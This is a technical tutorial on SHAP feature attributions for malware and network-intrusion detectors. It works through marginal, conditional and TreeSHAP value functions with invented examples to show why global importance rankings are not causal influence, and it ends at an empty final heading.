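# SHAP global feature importance for security classifiers, and why importance is not causal influence

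## Detection models, Shapley values and the global ranking

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's output among its input features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it as a way to explain single predictions. For one input, each feature gets a positive number if it raised the output and a negative number if it lowered it. Averaging the absolute values of those numbers over many inputs produces a ranking of features for the whole model. Security teams use such rankings to explain why a model flags certain files or network traffic, and *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) calls SHAP the standard tool for such explanations in malware detection. A high rank means that a feature moves the model's score a lot, but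 people often confuse this with the feature playing a part in causing or stopping an attack.

### Two kinds of detector

A detector here is a trained classifier that scores a file, flow or event as malicious or benign. Many detectors examine Windows programs without running them. Anderson and Roth (2018) published features from 1.1 million such files in *EMBER*, and their feature groups are still the usual starting point. A byte histogram counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. A byte-entropy histogram pairs those values with a measure of how random the surrounding bytes look, and high randomness often means that part of the file is compressed or encrypted. String features count printable text, including file paths, web addresses and registry keys. Header fields include the compile timestamp and linker version, section features give the size and entropy of each block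 of the program, and the import table lists the library functions that the program needs from Windows. One record in the dataset describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions, 170 strings and no digital signature. Some columns are harder to interpret because the accompanying code maps the names of imported functions to 1,024 numbered bins, so one column can stand for several functions.

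In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated the collection with 3.2 million files in six formats. Their code turns each file into a row of 2,568 numbers. They trained a detector on those rows with LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, which are small decision trees each fitted to correct the errors of earlier ones. With 500 rounds of boosting, the model caught 94.48% of the malicious test files while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones.

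The other kind of detector works on network flows. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) defines a flow as a sequence of packets between two endpoints that share the same addresses, ports and transport protocol. Software summarises each flow as a row of statistics. CICFlowMeter, the most popular tool for this, computes more than 80 of them, including duration, packet counts and packet lengths, with separate figures for each direction, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025). There is no standard set of statistics. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, found flows in 76.5% of the datasets published since 2020, but CICFlowMeter features in only 31% of the flow-based ones, so two studies that both rank "flow features" may be ranking different features. The classifier that takes these statistics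 as input can be linear, such as logistic regression, or a set of decision trees. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a typical tree-based classifier, built with the XGBoost library, that uses 100 boosted trees of at most six levels each to label each flow malicious or benign. Its designers preferred two classes to a longer list of attack types partly because the SHAP values are then easier to read in an investigator's report.

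Logistic regression and boosted trees both arrive at their score by addition. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results; a boosted model adds one number from each tree. In both cases the total is a log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "malicious" divided by the probability of "benign":

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −2 about 12%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. SHAP values have the same unit as the model output they explain. According to the SHAP library's documentation, XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers give log-odds by default, while scikit-learn random forests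 give probabilities. A SHAP value of 0.3 is therefore a modest change in a boosted model's output, but a change of 30 percentage points in a random forest's.

### The Shapley value

The rule for dividing the output is older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for games in which players earn something jointly and have to split it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. To settle one employee's pay, work out how much the profit rises when she joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the rises. In a detector the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

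$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} w(S)\,\bigl[v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_x(S)\bigr], \qquad w(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!}$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the input $x$, and $d$ is the number of features. $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The value function $v_x(S)$ is the model's output on $x$ when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket holds the change in output when $i$ becomes known too. The fraction $w(S)$ is the weight, which equals the chance that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are revealed one at a time in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) writes the formula in that form. The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms, far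 too many to add up directly for 2,568 features. Algorithms built for trees avoid this enumeration by using the trees' structure.

With two features, the sum has only two terms, each with a weight of ½. For example, an invented detector checks only whether a file has a high-entropy section and whether it imports a function for writing into another program's memory. The reference sample is ten files.

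| High entropy | Memory-writing import | Output (log-odds) | Files in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −2 | 4 |
| yes | no | −1 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 3 | 4 |

The average output over the ten files is 0.3. That is $v_x(\emptyset)$, the output when nothing is known. Now take a file with both features, for which the detector outputs 3. If only the entropy is known, keep it at "high" and borrow the import from the sample, where half the files have it: ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. If only the import is known, the same procedure gives ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Revealing entropy first takes the output from 0.3 to 1 and then to 3; revealing the import first takes it from 0.3 to 1.5 and then to 3. Averaging the two orders:

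$$\phi_{\text{entropy}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.3)+(3-1.5)\bigr] = 1.1$$

$$\phi_{\text{import}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.5-0.3)+(3-1)\bigr] = 1.6$$

The order in which the features are added matters because they reinforce each other. Entropy alone raises the output by 1 from its lowest value and the import alone raises it by 2, but together they raise it by 5. Averaging over the orders splits the extra 2 equally between them.

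The two SHAP values add up to 2.7, which is exactly the distance from the average output of 0.3 to this file's 3. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x), \qquad \phi_0 = v_x(\emptyset)$$

SHAP values have two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness, in the version that Lundberg and colleagues use for trees, means that a feature gets a value of zero if it never changes $v_x$, whatever else is already known. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in a new model as in the old one, for every group of other features, its SHAP value must not fall. Older ways of explaining trees are not consistent, so a feature's score can go down when the model is changed to depend more on it. Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley formula has all three properties among methods that explain an output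 as a sum of one number per feature.

That theorem assumes a rule for what a missing feature means but does not supply one. Mohseni and colleagues write that, for malware, the guarantees apply only after the analyst has decided what the players are, how to fill in missing features, which background distribution to use and how to map a partial set of features back to a real input.

### What the model outputs when a feature is unknown

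A trained detector cannot run on half a row, so something has to go in the empty places. In the example the missing feature came from the sample without regard to the known one. SHAP with that rule is marginal SHAP:

$$v_x^{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The known values $x_S$ stay fixed, the other features $X_{\bar S}$ come from the reference files, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those draws. Conditional SHAP draws the missing values only from inputs that share the known ones:

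$$v_x^{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Of the ten files, five have high entropy, and four of those five also have the import. Under the conditional rule, the output when only entropy is known is (4 × 3 − 1)/5 = 2.2 instead of 1. When only the import is known, it is 12/5 = 2.4. The SHAP values become 1.25 for entropy and 1.45 for the import, although the detector, file and sample are unchanged. Both pairs of SHAP values add up to 2.7, so local accuracy does not help choose between them.

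Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. The features of executables depend on one another. Mohseni and colleagues measured this dependence in EMBER's 2018 data and found that byte histograms, strings and byte entropy clustered together, as expected of measurements from the same file.

The names add to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then suggested assuming independence to make the computation practical, which in effect gives the marginal rule. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because the intervention changes only the model's inputs, not the things they describe. Researchers still dispute which rule suits correlated features.

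### From single files to a ranking

A global ranking depends on two sets of data, the background data and the explained set. The background data is the sample that supplies values for unknown features, and it also sets the average output from which every explanation starts. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows. If the user supplies none, the library's tree explainer uses counts of how many training examples went down each branch. The explained set is the collection of inputs whose SHAP values go into the average. The library's own examples often pass the same table for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

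The usual global score is the mean absolute SHAP. For feature $i$ over $n$ explained inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ it is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

We use the example's ten files as both the background and the explained set. Under the marginal rule, the SHAP values, in the order of the table's rows, are −0.9, 0.6, −1.4 and 1.1 for entropy and −1.4, −1.9, 1.1 and 1.6 for the import. When each row is weighted by its number of files, the mean absolute SHAP value is 1.0 for entropy and 1.5 for the import, so the import ranks first. The ranking needs absolute values because the signed values cancel, giving both features an average of exactly zero.

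Analysts usually see these numbers in a plot. SHAP's *bar plot* draws one horizontal bar per feature, with the longest at the top. The length of each bar is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. By default the plot shows at most ten bars, which for an EMBER2024 detector is fewer than one in 250 features. The bars don't show direction, so a feature that mostly marks files as benign can have the same bar as one that mostly marks them as malicious.

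SHAP's *beeswarm plot* restores the direction of each feature's contribution. Each feature has a row, with one dot for each explained input. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's own value, by default from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many inputs have similar SHAP values. *An explainable Recursive Feature Elimination to detect Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) uses such a plot to explain a random forest that detects long-running, targeted intrusions in network flows. High values of flow duration and of the initial TCP window size generally push the model toward "Normal", and low values push it toward an attack. To interpret left and right correctly, readers need to know which class the plot explains, because the library returns separate SHAP values for each class of a scikit-learn forest, and swapping the class reverses the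 plot.

### Three questions

People take a ranking like this as an answer to three questions: what the model's score depends on, what is associated with attacks in the data, and what would change if someone acted on the feature. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for networks of connected devices, goes from the first question to the third in one short passage. It reports that flow duration is the model's dominant predictor, with a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.34. It then explains this result with a claim about the traffic itself, that floods of junk traffic and infected machines contacting their controllers produce unusually long or short flows. From there it concludes that administrators can turn SHAP rankings directly into detection rules, such as an alert on any flow longer than some threshold.

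That last step treats the ranking as a guide to action, and a rule on duration gives attackers a reason to change how long their flows last. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, describes the general temptation to assume that tools that help explain a model's behavior can also show decision makers which features to manipulate to get a different outcome.

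## Linear detectors: from coefficients to a ranking

For a logistic-regression detector, an analyst can work out every SHAP value by hand. The model's log-odds are an intercept $b$ plus one weighted term per feature:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j} \beta_j x_j$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in log-odds when feature $j$ goes up by one unit. Because the model only adds terms, averaging over the background data under the marginal rule gives the same result as plugging in each unknown feature's background mean, $\mu_j$. With the features in $S$ known, the output is therefore

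$$v_x^{\text{marg}}(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mu_j$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $\beta_i\mu_i$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The difference is the same whichever features came before it, and the Shapley weights sum to 1, so the average over all orders is just that difference:

$$\phi_i(x) = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit the formula to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They give the starting value $\phi_0$ as $b$, but the values add up to the model's output only if $\phi_0 = b + \sum_j \beta_j\mu_j$. The two expressions are equal when, for example, every feature has a mean of zero.

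The ten-file example becomes linear if its two features no longer reinforce each other. Suppose the log-odds start at −2, high entropy always adds 1, and the memory-writing import always adds 2. A file with both features now scores 1 instead of 3. Each feature appears in half the files, so both means are ½ and the average output is −0.5. For a file with both features, the SHAP values are 1 × (1 − ½) = 0.5 for entropy and 2 × (1 − ½) = 1 for the import. They add up to 1.5, the difference between the file's score of 1 and the average of −0.5.

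Using $\beta_i x_i$ as the feature's contribution compares the file with one where the feature is zero, and zero can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show this with a model that uses height, weight and gender. With zero as the reference point, being male contributes nothing if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. With the mean as the reference point, both codings give the same contribution. A detector has the same problem with a column that could code either "signed" or "unsigned" as 1.

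### From SHAP values to a ranking

For a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$ simplifies to

$$I_i = |\beta_i| \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|x_i^{(k)} - \mu_i\bigr|$$

If the explained set matches the background data, the second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, its average distance from its mean. A feature that hardly varies can therefore rank below one that varies a lot, even if the first has the larger coefficient.

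An invented flow detector has a coefficient of 0.02 per second on flow duration and a coefficient of 3 on the share of packets that open a connection. If the mean absolute deviations are 40 seconds and 0.1, the SHAP importances are 0.8 and 0.3, so duration ranks first even though its coefficient is 150 times smaller. Measuring duration in hours raises its coefficient to 72, so it would then rank first by raw coefficient as well. Its SHAP importance stays at 0.8 because the deviation shrinks by the same factor as the coefficient grows.

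This holds only if the model stays the same. Retraining after a change of units can produce a different model, because many logistic-regression tools penalise large coefficients, and a coefficient's size depends on the feature's units.

Analysts also commonly remove units by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. For features with a bell-shaped distribution, the mean absolute deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations, so both methods rank the features in the same order. The rankings can differ for yes/no features, which are common in malware data.

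### A rare strong indicator and a common weak one

Suppose a yes/no feature has coefficient $w$ and occurs in a fraction $p$ of files, and that the explained set matches the background. Its mean is $p$. A file with the feature gets a SHAP value of $w(1-p)$, and a file without it gets $-wp$. Weighting the two sizes by how often they occur gives

$$I = p\cdot|w|(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot|w|p = 2|w|\,p(1-p)$$

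For a given coefficient, importance is highest when half the files have the feature and falls towards zero as the feature becomes very rare or nearly universal. Compare a rare, strong indicator with a common, weak one:

| | Rare and strong | Common and weak |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient $w$ | 5 | 0.2 |
| Share of files $p$ | 0.1% | 50% |
| SHAP value when present | 4.995 | 0.1 |
| SHAP value when absent | −0.005 | −0.1 |
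| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.1 |

The rare indicator's coefficient is 25 times as large as the other feature's, but its mean absolute SHAP value is only a tenth as large. Ranking features by the absolute coefficient times the feature's standard deviation would instead put the rare indicator first. To match the other feature's mean absolute SHAP value, the rare indicator would have to occur in about 1% of files or have a coefficient of about 50.

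Yet the rare indicator can decide how a file that has it is classified. It raises the score of a file from −2 to 3, which raises the probability of "malicious" from 12% to 95%. The common indicator never moves a file's score more than 0.1 from the average. In a collection the size of EMBER2024, a feature with $p$ = 0.001 would occur in about 3,200 files. An analyst who drops features by rank could remove the main reason the model catches those files, even though the low rank is correct as an average over all files.

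The two terms in the formula are equal, so files without the feature contribute half of its importance. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a worked example on film reviews, notes that words missing from a text are sometimes as important as those present. For the rare indicator, half of the score comes from the one file in a thousand that contains it, and the other half comes from tiny negative values spread over the remaining 999.

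The mean of such a feature is also hard to estimate from a small background sample. SHAP's Independent masker, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, keeps at most 100 background rows by default. About nine in ten random samples of that size would contain no file with the rare indicator. An analyst can instead calculate the mean and covariance from the full dataset and pass them directly to SHAP's linear explainer.

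### Sharing credit between correlated features

The conditional rule, which accounts for correlation between features, is easier to apply to a linear model than to other models. A linear model's average output over the possible values of the unknown features equals its output at their average values. The analyst therefore needs only the expected values of the unknown features given the known ones, not their full distribution.

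Even those are hard to estimate in general, so the usual method assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. The expected values of the unknown features then have an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, and the subscripts select the rows and columns for the unknown and known features. In effect, the formula predicts each unknown feature from the known ones by linear regression.

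With two features that have equal variances and correlation $\rho$, the Shapley average simplifies to

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 d_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 d_1 - \beta_1 d_2)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the features' distances from their means. The first term is marginal SHAP. The second moves credit between the two features, and $\phi_2$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the ten-file sample, entropy and the import have a correlation of 0.6. For a file with both, entropy's SHAP value rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and the import's falls from 1 to 0.85. Over all ten files, mean absolute SHAP rises from 0.5 to 0.71 for entropy and falls from 1 to 0.97 for the import, so the two features are much closer. These features are not Gaussian, but the values are still exact because each feature is yes/no, and a straight line can always fit the average of one feature at the two values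 of the other.

Now suppose the detector ignores entropy and keeps only the coefficient of 2 on the import. Marginal SHAP gives entropy zero, but the correlation-aware version gives it a mean absolute SHAP of 0.3, because the import is more likely when entropy is high. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, but correlation-aware SHAP still gave that feature credit because it correlated with features the model used.

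"True to the Model or True to the Data?" describes marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and the correlation-aware version as "true to the data", and tests each on a task. For a model of loan defaults, it sets each applicant's features to their means in order of SHAP value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the correlation-aware one. This is expected because $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is how much the output drops when feature $i$ is set to its mean.

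The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model whose training sets many coefficients to zero, often keeping only one of several correlated features. The correlation-aware ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. Marginal SHAP recovered more of them when the team replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features. For a security team, the marginal version is better for explaining what a deployed linear detector computes, while the correlation-aware version is more useful for finding other features that carry the same information.

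With many features, the correlation-aware version needs an average over a huge number of feature groups. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, write the exact result as

$$\phi_i(x) = \beta^{\top} M_i(\Sigma)\,(x-\mu)$$

The matrix $M_i$ contains the average over groups. It depends on the covariances but not on the file, so a program can calculate it once and use it for every file. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* describes how the library estimates the matrices from random feature orders. Each explanation then takes only matrix multiplication. Estimating the matrices can still be slow. In the gene experiment it took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and training the Elastic Net took seconds.

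In the SHAP library, the `LinearExplainer` class handles both versions. Older code chose between them with the `feature_perturbation` option, which SHAP has deprecated, and the choice now depends on the masker. The Independent and Partition maskers give marginal SHAP, while the Impute masker, which predicts missing features from observed ones, gives the correlation-aware version. The sparse format, which stores only non-zero entries and suits tables of rare strings or imports, works only with marginal SHAP.

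Another problem with the correlation-aware version is that the covariance matrix has no inverse when one feature is an exact combination of others, for example when a flow table has a column for total packets and one for each direction. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the linear explainer has warned about this since version 0.52.0, released in May.

### What is exact and what is assumed

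The marginal formula is exact for any linear model with fixed coefficients and background means, even if the features are strongly correlated. Descriptions of the formula often say that it assumes independent features. The proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) needs that assumption because it starts from the conditional rule, which agrees with the marginal rule when features are independent. An analyst who starts with the marginal rule doesn't need the assumption.

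The correlation-aware version has two sources of error. The library estimates its matrices by random sampling, so results can vary between runs. The Gaussian assumption also introduces bias when it is wrong, which Chen and colleagues say is usually the case in practice. For example, when several yes/no features are known, the regression can predict a value above 1 or below 0 for another, which no real file could have.

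Exact SHAP values also describe only the model that training happened to produce. When features are strongly correlated, very different sets of coefficients can predict equally well, and each set can rank the features differently.

For logistic regression, all of this applies to log-odds. The simple formula does not work for probabilities, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale depends on that feature's value but not on the others', while on the probability scale it depends on the values of all the features and on how much they vary.

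The starting point differs too. In the linear version of the ten-file example, the average log-odds of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 38%, but the average of the ten probabilities is 42%.

Aas and colleagues consider log-odds the more natural scale for adding contributions, because a partial sum of probability contributions can fall below 0 or above 1. They acknowledge that people find log-odds contributions hard to interpret.

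## Tree detectors: two algorithms that can rank features differently

A linear detector has one coefficient per feature, and its SHAP values follow directly from these coefficients. A tree has no such coefficients because the effect of a split depends on the splits above it. Trees can fit thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum misses, which can make their feature rankings more accurate. Lundberg and colleagues showed this with health records from 14,407 people. They simulated a risk of death that depended only on age and body mass index, and changed the effect of body mass index in steps from a straight line to a U shape. As the relationship became more curved, a penalised logistic regression gave more weight to features that played no part in the simulated risk, while boosted trees used only age and body mass index. The simulated labels had no noise, so the gap may be smaller for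 a real detector.

The name TreeSHAP covers two algorithms for explaining tree models. Both compute exact Shapley values without evaluating every subset of features, but they use different value functions, so they can rank the same detector's features differently.

### A detector with two features

Let E be 1 if a file has a high-entropy section, and let S be 1 if it has no valid signature. The detector is a single tree that outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Of ten files, four have E = S = 1, four have E = S = 0, one has E = 1 and S = 0, and one has E = 0 and S = 1. The average output is 0.4.

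Training could produce either of two trees for this detector. One checks E first and checks S only if E is 1. The other checks S first. Both trees give the same output for every file. Swapping E and S changes neither the data nor the function, so there is no reason to rank one feature above the other.

Marginal and conditional SHAP both respect this symmetry. For a file with E = S = 1, marginal SHAP takes the output to be 0.5 when only one feature is known, because half of all files have the other one. Conditional SHAP takes it to be 0.8, because four of the five files with one feature also have the other. The SHAP value is the same for both features under either rule:

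$$\phi^{\text{marg}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.4)+(1-0.5)\bigr] = 0.30$$

$$\phi^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.4)+(1-0.8)\bigr] = 0.30$$

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

To find the output when only some features are known, path-dependent TreeSHAP starts at the root. If the split uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch the file would take. If the feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training files that went down that branch. It repeats this at every split until it reaches the leaves.

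Since S is now a feature, let $K$ be the set of known features. For a node $n$ with children $a$ and $b$, let $r$ be the number of training files that reached each node. The output is then

$$G(n)=\begin{cases}\text{leaf value} & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf}\\[4pt] G(\text{child that } x \text{ goes to}) & \text{if } n \text{ splits on a feature in } K\\[4pt] \dfrac{r_a\,G(a)+r_b\,G(b)}{r_n} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

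and $v_x(K)$ is $G$ at the root. The trained model already stores the counts, so the algorithm needs no background data.

Take the tree with E at the root. Half of the training files have E = 0 and go straight to a leaf with output 0. The other half go on to the split on S, where 80% have S = 1. For the file with E = S = 1:

- If nothing is known, the algorithm averages at both splits: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
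- If only E is known, it follows E = 1 and averages at the split on S, which gives 0.8.
- If only S is known, it averages at the root and follows S = 1 below it: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If both are known, it reaches the leaf with output 1.

The SHAP values are no longer equal:

$$\phi_E = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.4)+(1-0.5)\bigr] = 0.45$$

$$\phi_S = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.4)+(1-0.8)\bigr] = 0.15$$

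With S at the root, the values switch, and S gets 0.45 and E gets 0.15.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, E at root | Path-dependent, S at root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| S only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of E** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **SHAP value of S** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

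The path-dependent columns mix the other two rules. With E at the root, the counts at the split on S come only from files with high entropy, so knowing E changes the estimate for S, as under the conditional rule. The counts at the root come from all the files, so knowing S doesn't change the estimate for E, as under the marginal rule. The algorithm therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction, which depends on the tree's layout.

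Repeating this walk for every group of features would take too long, so the fast version handles all groups in a single pass. For each leaf, it keeps two numbers for every feature on the path from the root. The number $o_i$ is 1 if the file's value of feature $i$ leads towards the leaf, and 0 if it leads away. The number $z_i$ is the share of training files that continue towards the leaf at the splits on feature $i$. A known feature multiplies the leaf's weight by $o_i$, and an unknown one multiplies it by $z_i$. A leaf with value $c$ therefore adds

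$$c\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_{K} w(K)\prod_{j\in K} o_j \prod_{j\notin K} z_j$$

to the SHAP value of feature $i$. Here $K$ covers all groups of the other features on the path, and $w(K)$ is the Shapley weight when only the features on the path count as players.

In the example, only the leaf with value 1 matters. Both $o$ values are 1, while $z_E$ = 0.5 and $z_S$ = 0.8. E gets 0.5 × (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1) = 0.45, and S gets 0.2 × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1) = 0.15, the same as before. The difference comes from the factor $o_i - z_i$, which is 0.5 for E and 0.2 for S. The split on E sends half of the files that reach it away from the leaf, but the split on S sends away only a fifth, because the split on E has already removed most of the files that S would have excluded.

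The Shapley weight depends only on how many features a group contains, so the algorithm can keep one running total per group size instead of a list of groups. It updates these totals as it moves down the tree and, at each leaf, removes each feature in turn to compute its share. Lundberg and colleagues checked the results against the slow version on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

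### Interventional TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP values by comparing the explained file with one background file at a time. For each group $K$ of features, it needs the tree's output for a mixed file that takes the features in $K$ from the explained file and the rest from the background file. It then averages the resulting SHAP values over all background files.

The 2019 paper presented the algorithm without a proof. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, supplied one, along with a step-by-step account. The algorithm sends both files down the tree together:

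1. If both files take the same branch, it follows that branch, and the split has no effect on the comparison.
2. If they take different branches at a feature that has not separated them before, it explores both. On one branch it records that the feature comes from the explained file, and on the other that it comes from the background file.
3. If they differ at a feature it has already recorded, it follows the file that supplies the feature on this path.

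Suppose the algorithm reaches a leaf with value $c$ after taking $a$ features from the explained file and $b$ from the background file. The leaf then adds

$$+\,c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{to each of the } a \text{ features}, \qquad -\,c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{to each of the } b \text{ features.}$$

These formulas replace the sum over all groups, because each leaf contributes only for the one mixture that reaches it.

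For the file with E = S = 1 and the ten files as background data, there are four cases:

- Four background files are identical to it, so both features get 0.
- Four have E = S = 0. The leaf with value 1 needs both features from the explained file, so each gets ½.
- One has E = 0 and S = 1. Only E differs, so E gets 1 and S gets 0.
- One has E = 1 and S = 0, so S gets 1 and E gets 0.

The average for E is 0.4 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, and S has the same average. Putting S at the root changes the order of the walk but not the result, because every number comes from the tree's output for a complete row.

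Laberge and Pequignot point out that each comparison answers a contrastive question, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another. For a malware detector, the question is why one file scores higher than a particular background file.

### From one tree to a whole detector

A boosted detector adds up the outputs of its trees. If the trees compute $g_1, \dots, g_T$, then the output when only the features in $K$ are known is also a sum, and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts such outputs with fixed weights. The SHAP values therefore add up tree by tree:

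$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(f) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_i(g_t)$$

A random forest averages its trees' outputs, so under both algorithms, its SHAP values are the averages of its trees' SHAP values. A feature that a tree never uses gets a value of zero from that tree, so each calculation involves only the features in one tree, even if the detector has thousands of features.

A feature can push a file's score up in one tree and down in another, so the ranking has to sum the feature's SHAP values for each file over all trees before taking the absolute value. Averaging absolute values tree by tree would make such a feature look too important.

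The path-dependent values also add up only to the log-odds, and Lundberg and colleagues found no simple way to adjust them for the conversion to a probability. The interventional algorithm can handle the conversion because it works with complete background rows. SHAP therefore offers explanations of a model's probability or loss only with the interventional algorithm.

In the worst case, the running times for one explained file are

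$$\text{path-dependent: } O(TLD^2), \qquad \text{interventional: } O(TRL)$$

where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree, $D$ the greatest depth and $R$ the number of background rows. Using the slow walk for all $M$ features would take $O(TLM2^M)$.

Suppose a flow detector has 100 trees of six levels, with at most 64 leaves each. Ignoring constant factors, the path-dependent algorithm takes up to 230,400 steps per flow. The interventional algorithm takes up to 640,000 steps with 100 background rows and 6.4 million with 1,000. Enumerating every subset of 80 flow features would take about 6 × 10²⁹ steps. By this count, the interventional algorithm is faster only when there are fewer than $D^2$ background rows, where $D$ is the tree depth. The limit is 36 rows for this detector and 900 for a random forest with trees 30 levels deep.

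Newer algorithms are faster, but some are less accurate. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that one fast method, Linear TreeShap, can have up to 10¹⁵ times the numerical error of their own method. shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, now uses a related method that its developers describe as numerically exact at any tree depth. These newer algorithms change how quickly and accurately a program computes path-dependent values, but not how those values depend on the tree's layout.

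### The effect on the ranking

A ranking needs the SHAP values of all ten files, not only those with E = S = 1. With E at the root, they are:

| E | S | Files | Marginal, E | Marginal, S | Path-dependent, E | Path-dependent, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
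| **Mean absolute SHAP** | | | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.325** | **0.205** |

The features tie under both marginal SHAP (0.25 each) and conditional SHAP (0.28 each). Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives entropy 0.325 and the missing signature 0.205, so entropy's bar is about 60% longer. If training had put the missing signature at the root, its bar would be the longer one.

This gap comes entirely from the order of two splits, and the detector needs both features to flag anything. An analyst could easily misread the gap as showing that the detector relies mainly on entropy, and a security team might then decide that it can do without signature checks.

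### The same function, different values

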